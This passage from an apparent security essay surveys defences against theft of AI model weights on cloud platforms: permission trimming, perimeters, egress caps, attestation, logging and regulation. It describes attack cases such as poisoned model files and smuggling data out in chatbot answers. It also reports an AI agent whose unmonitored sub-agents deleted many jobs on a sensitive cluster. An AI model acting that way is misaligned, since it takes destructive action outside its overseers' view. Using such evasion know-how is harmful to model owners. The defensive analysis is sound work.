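Using a custom account for predictions also adds a link between identities, because the customer has to make Google's main service agent an administrator of that account. Anyone who took over the main agent could then probably use the custom account as well. This risk seems acceptable, since the attackers in the published cases took over other identities, but it is a reason to give custom accounts only the permissions they need.

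The hardest objection to answer is that customers can't administer the tenant projects where Google keeps the serving copies. They control little beyond which models share a project and which account a container runs under. Google's platform also fetches container images under its own default account, and customers can't substitute another for this purpose, so a company shouldn't put weights in an image. Google's release notes from May 19 to November 23, 2026 list many new controls for agents but no reduction in the default service agents' permissions.

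### Trimming unused permissions automatically

Google and Amazon both offer tools that identify permissions an identity hasn't used and suggest removing them. *Permissions on the Loose* showed that identities have excess permissions, but not that automatic trimming removes the right ones. Unit 42, Aqua Security, and Shparaga and Hasson all recommend narrower permissions, but none of them tested a trimming tool on their attacks.

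A tool that removes only the permissions an identity has never used will probably do poorly against weight theft in particular. A thief needs permission to read stored files, and almost every training job uses that permission. The tool will therefore keep it, even if the job reads one bucket and could read fifty. The tool would have to compare the buckets the job has read with those it could read. Use of Amazon's PassRole permission is even harder to check, because it leaves no log entry of its own.

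Trimming can also remove permissions that an identity will need later. Suppose a tool removes any permission unused for 90 days, and a workload needs a certain permission n times a year on average, at random moments. The chance that the workload doesn't use the permission in a given 90-day period, and so loses it, is e^(−90n/365).

| Average uses per year | Chance that the tool removes a permission the workload needs |
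|---|---|
| 12 | 5% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 1 | 78% |

The permissions most at risk of automated removal are therefore those for rare events, such as restoring an older model after a bad release. A company could exempt these by hand, but someone would have to identify them, which is much of the work that automation was supposed to save.

A simpler check flags any role whose storage permissions cover every bucket, whether or not the role has used them. Aqua Security sells a scanner that looks for such policies but gives no figures on how many it finds or how often customers fix them. This check would have flagged SageMaker's old default role on the day AWS created it, without waiting 90 days for a usage record.

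## Protections that still work after an identity is stolen

An attacker who takes over an identity that can read the weights does not need to escalate privileges. Narrow permissions reduce the number of such identities, but at least one has to remain. Attackers also look for credentials in the programs around a model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes intruders harvesting credentials in attacks on AI gateways, which are programs that pass a company's prompts to model services.

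Any remaining protection has to check something besides the identity, such as where a request comes from or which software sent it.

### Perimeters around the storage

A service perimeter is a boundary a customer sets around a group of cloud projects or accounts. The cloud provider blocks requests that cross it, even from an identity with permission to read the file. Google's version is VPC Service Controls, Azure has network security perimeters, and Amazon's customers build one from organisation-wide policies.

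A perimeter can check where a request comes from. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists a control that rejects requests from outside approved networks to operate on sensitive resources, even if the credentials are valid. This is meant to make a stolen token useless on the attacker's own machines. A perimeter can also check where data is going, so that a thief working inside it can't copy a file to a bucket in an outside account. Anthropic uses cloud policies to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter.

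The researchers who attacked Vertex AI all obtained access tokens. A perimeter around the customer's project should have blocked requests using those tokens from the researchers' own computers. But an attacker who can run code on the platform can send the request from there. The custom job in ModeLeak ran where the customer expects its training jobs to run, and training jobs are supposed to read buckets. The perimeter would then have to stop the data on its way out. It governs only requests to the provider's own services, so the job could still send the file to an ordinary web server unless a firewall blocked it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

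In Pickle in the Middle, a perimeter would have blocked the upload to the attacker's bucket if the upload had started on a machine inside the perimeter. If a data scientist had uploaded the model from a laptop outside the perimeter, the attacker would still have received it, because the bucket was outside too.

A customer also can't put a perimeter around buckets it doesn't administer. The serving copies that Unit 42 found were in Google's tenant project, so the customer depends on Google to refuse suspicious requests for them. Exceptions weaken a perimeter too. A company that pays an outside firm to serve its models has to let that firm through the perimeter, and a thief who takes over the firm's systems may be able to use the same exception.

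### Capping the outgoing traffic

If the attacker finds a way to send data out, the owner can still limit how fast it leaves. A file of s bytes takes 8s/r seconds to cross a connection that carries r bits per second.

| Files | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
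| The same model, compressed | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Adapter | 168 MB | 1.3 seconds | 2.2 minutes |

A cap on transfer speed that makes a large model take nine days to steal gives a security team a reasonable chance of noticing the theft. The same cap does little to protect an adapter, which takes two minutes to steal, because the team has almost no chance of noticing in that time.

Lowering the cap enough to protect an adapter would leave too little bandwidth for normal service. To make stealing an adapter take nine days, the owner would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 1,700 bits, or 210 characters, per second. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second, at four characters each, sends about 200 characters a second, so the owner could answer only one user at a time. A cap of 10 Mbit/s leaves room for around 6,000 such answers at once, ignoring network overhead. A developer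 that sends out mostly text can therefore serve its users under a cap that makes its largest models slow to steal.

The cap has to apply to the whole environment. If a hundred machines may each send 10 Mbit/s, a thief who controls all of them can get the 1 TB model out in a little over two hours. Compressing the weights first can also shorten the transfer.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits as the most experimental of the company's new controls and their first version as preliminary. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove a model before someone noticed. To set them, the company also had to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. The document gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't do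 the calculation above for Claude.

Even a strict cap has to let answers through, so malicious code in a serving container could hide pieces of a file in them if the attacker can also send prompts to the endpoint. Stealing an adapter at 10 KB per answer would take about 16,800 answers, which is a lot for an internal claims tool but not for a busy public chatbot. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes a prototype that checks whether answers came from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to protect the integrity of the model's output, but such a check should also make it harder to smuggle data out.

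### A second person's approval

Anthropic also requires employees who want to access model weights to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Someone who steals one employee's account therefore can't get the weights without deceiving or compromising a second employee.

Requiring a second person's approval works well for people, but most of the attacks on managed platforms took over a service identity. A serving container may need to reload its model when nobody is available to approve it. If the container's identity has standing permission to read the weights, an attacker who takes it over can read them without anyone's approval. The approval has to come earlier, when somebody deploys the code that will run under that identity. Reducing the number of such identities also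 helps. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

Short sessions have a similar limit. Anthropic makes privileged cloud identities authenticate again every hour. In an hour at 10 Mbit/s, a thief could take 4.5 GB, which is less than half a percent of a 1 TB model but about 27 adapters. Malicious code that stays on a machine can usually get a new token from the metadata service.

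### What the laboratories say they can stop

Anthropic aims these controls at criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It says its protections don't cover governments with novel attack chains, or "sophisticated insiders", which includes anyone with persistent access to systems that process the weights. Those exclusions cover most of the threats that RAND's SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

The company's August 2026 Risk Report repeats the list of ten controls, with caveats on six of them redacted, according to a security researcher's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company's report also states that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes. It warns that the incentive to steal weights grows as developers close other routes through tighter customer checks and defences against distillation. That seems right for an attacker who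 wants a frontier model, but probably not for one who wants an insurer's adapter.

Claude also runs on machines owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage must cover spies at those three companies, whose staff have physical access to the machines. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access to deployed models. Outsiders can't check how well those controls work. The post's argument is serious if an employee with physical access to a server can read its memory.

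Anthropic has made some progress towards cutting its most sensitive systems off from the internet. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

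METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies, but few have described their controls in comparable detail. OpenAI, writing about its partnerships with governments, mentions hardware-backed security and strong cryptography, and says nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval. These statements are too general to test against a particular attack. Specific statements can also become less binding over time. Earlier editions of Anthropic's policy listed required controls, but Anthropic later dropped the lists as "overly rigid".

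### Keys that only approved software receives

Cloud providers already encrypt stored files, which protects them if someone steals a disk, but the storage system decrypts them for any identity with permission to read them. On Amazon's cloud, a customer can encrypt files with its own key and require a separate permission to decrypt with it. A thief whose stolen identity has only the storage permission then cannot read the files.

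A stronger design makes the key depend on which software is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a cryptographic proof of what it is running. The owner of a model would use it like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts only the encrypted files in the bucket.
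2. The owner gives the key to a key broker, a service that releases keys under set conditions, along with a list of approved programs. The list identifies each program by its measurement, a hash of its code.
3. A serving program starts in a trusted execution environment and asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that works only once.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the challenge, the program's measurement and a public key that the program has just created. The graphics chip signs one too if the owner requires it.
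5. The broker checks that the signatures trace back to the chips' manufacturers, that nobody has revoked their certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the program is on the list.
6. The broker encrypts the model's key so that only that running program can open it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

A thief with a stolen identity can still download the file, but it is encrypted. This would have stopped the custom job in ModeLeak, because the attacker's code would have had a different measurement from any approved program.

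The poisoned model in ModeLeak is a harder test of these protections. With attestation, the model's altered container would have had the wrong measurement, so the broker would not have given it the keys that decrypt the models deployed beside it. Unit 42 would have copied the adapters but could not have used them.

In Pickle in the Middle, however, Hadad put the malicious code in a model file and left the serving software unchanged. If every deployment used the same serving software, Hadad's container would have had the same measurement as the target's, and a broker that checked only the measurement would have released the target's key to it. The owner has to tie each key to one deployment, for instance by including a hash of the model file in the measurement. The protection also fails if the poisoned model and the target share an environment, as they might on a server that loads many adapters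 onto one base model. The target's weights are then already decrypted in memory that the malicious code may be able to read.

Anyone who can edit the broker's list can approve a program that copies the weights, so their account becomes a new target and belongs in the permission graph. A training job also has the decrypted weights of the model it produces, at least until it saves them.

A customer can't turn this on alone for a managed endpoint, because the provider would have to run the endpoint on suitable hardware and give the customer's broker access to the proof. Otherwise, the customer has to rent confidential machines and run the serving software itself.

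### The Weight Custody Manifest

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a standard for this exchange in September 2026. The standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, is meant for developers who hand their weights to customers. The developer signs the conditions under which someone may decrypt the model, and can withdraw access later if those conditions change.

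If Mistral had been able to enforce such a manifest, the customer whose employee leaked Miqu could have run the model without holding a decrypted copy. But withdrawing access wouldn't help once somebody has a decrypted copy.

There is little evidence so far that the standard works. It is a developer preview, and it passes all 91 tests in its public suite. But Pogorelec found that the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The tests also skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. They show that the code follows its own rules, but finding out whether the hardware protection works would require a separate test on real machines. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud.

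### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

The broker in step 5 trusts a signature because only a genuine chip should be able to make it. But an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can make equally valid signatures, and Pogorelec notes that the broker can't tell them from the chip's own.

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack placed a small device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but in a way that leaves patterns an observer can exploit. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, and TEE.fail did so on recent Intel hardware. TEE.fail also showed that the weakness undermines attestation for NVIDIA's graphics chips, which relies on the processor beside them. Intel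 and AMD say their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

Someone who has only stolen a cloud identity can't open a server in the provider's data centre. The provider's own technicians can, and a government might be able to, so these attacks matter for the argument about cloud companies' staff. An attacker could also buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to sign false statements about a machine somewhere else. A broker can limit this by accepting only chips known to be in a particular data centre.

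For theft through cloud permissions, then, attestation is still a large improvement. It is a much weaker promise against whoever owns the building.

### Who would notice the read

Many companies could not find out afterwards whether somebody copied a model, because the clouds don't record reads of stored files by default.

| Platform | What it records automatically | What the customer has to turn on |
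|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Changes to resources and permissions | Data Access logs, which record reads of files in buckets |
| AWS | Management events, such as the creation of a role | Data events, which record reads of files in S3 |
| Azure | Management operations, in the activity log | Resource logs for the storage account |

The providers leave these logs off largely because a busy bucket generates a huge number of entries and customers pay to keep them. Google does log BigQuery reads automatically, so a thief who used the Custom Code Service Agent to take a dataset from BigQuery and a model from a bucket could leave a record of the dataset theft but not the model theft.

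Turning on logging in the customer's project doesn't record reads of the serving copies either. The provider owns the buckets that hold those copies, so it keeps any record of who read them.

A log entry records the identity, the file, the time and usually the network address of the request. When a thief uses a service identity, most of these details look normal. Suppose the insurer's endpoint starts a new copy of its serving container 40 times a day and reads the adapter each time. A theft adds one read of the same file by the same identity to 14,600 legitimate reads a year. The network address is the best clue if the thief uses the token from elsewhere, and Amazon's GuardDuty service raises an alert when somebody uses a virtual machine's credentials outside AWS. But if the thief runs malicious code inside the container, the request comes from the expected address.

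Decoys avoid some of this difficulty. Anthropic lists honeypots, fake resources meant to attract intruders, among its monitoring measures. An insurer could create a bucket with a tempting name and put a worthless model file in it. No job needs to read that file, so a single read justifies an alarm. Decoys work best against a thief who is looking around with an identity that has broad access. They do nothing against one who already knows which file to take.

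Even companies that invest heavily in monitoring have gaps in it. ai.rud.is recounts an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the sub-agents that the agent started. People found out only because one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Someone who only copied files would not have been noticed this way. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for signs of theft and sabotage.

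Detection also has to be faster than the transfer. If transfer speed is capped, an alert that takes ten minutes to reach a person could still save most of a large model, but the much smaller adapter would already be gone. The company would at least know which credential to revoke and what it had lost.

### What the law requires, and of whom

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They choose the protections themselves but face fines if they don't follow what they publish.

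Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, as Anthropic explains in its endorsement of the law. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a theft that causes neither may not have to be reported. A federal proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights.

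The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under the code, they state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights include encryption, attested hardware and controls on copying, though a developer may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might document its security goals and measures. The Act's original timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026.

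Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act is likely to cover a customer's fine-tuned model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Fully fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens of support transcripts takes about 4.2 × 10^19, or one 50,000th of the threshold. The original model also used too little computing power to fall under SB 53 or the Act's presumption of systemic risk.

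The EU code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. That makes sense for preventing catastrophes, since a thief gains no dangerous ability that a free download wouldn't provide. It also means the code wasn't written to protect the commercial value of a company's tuning.

Calls for stricter rules are mostly about the same few developers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That change would not cover the insurer, which would still decide for itself how to secure its model.
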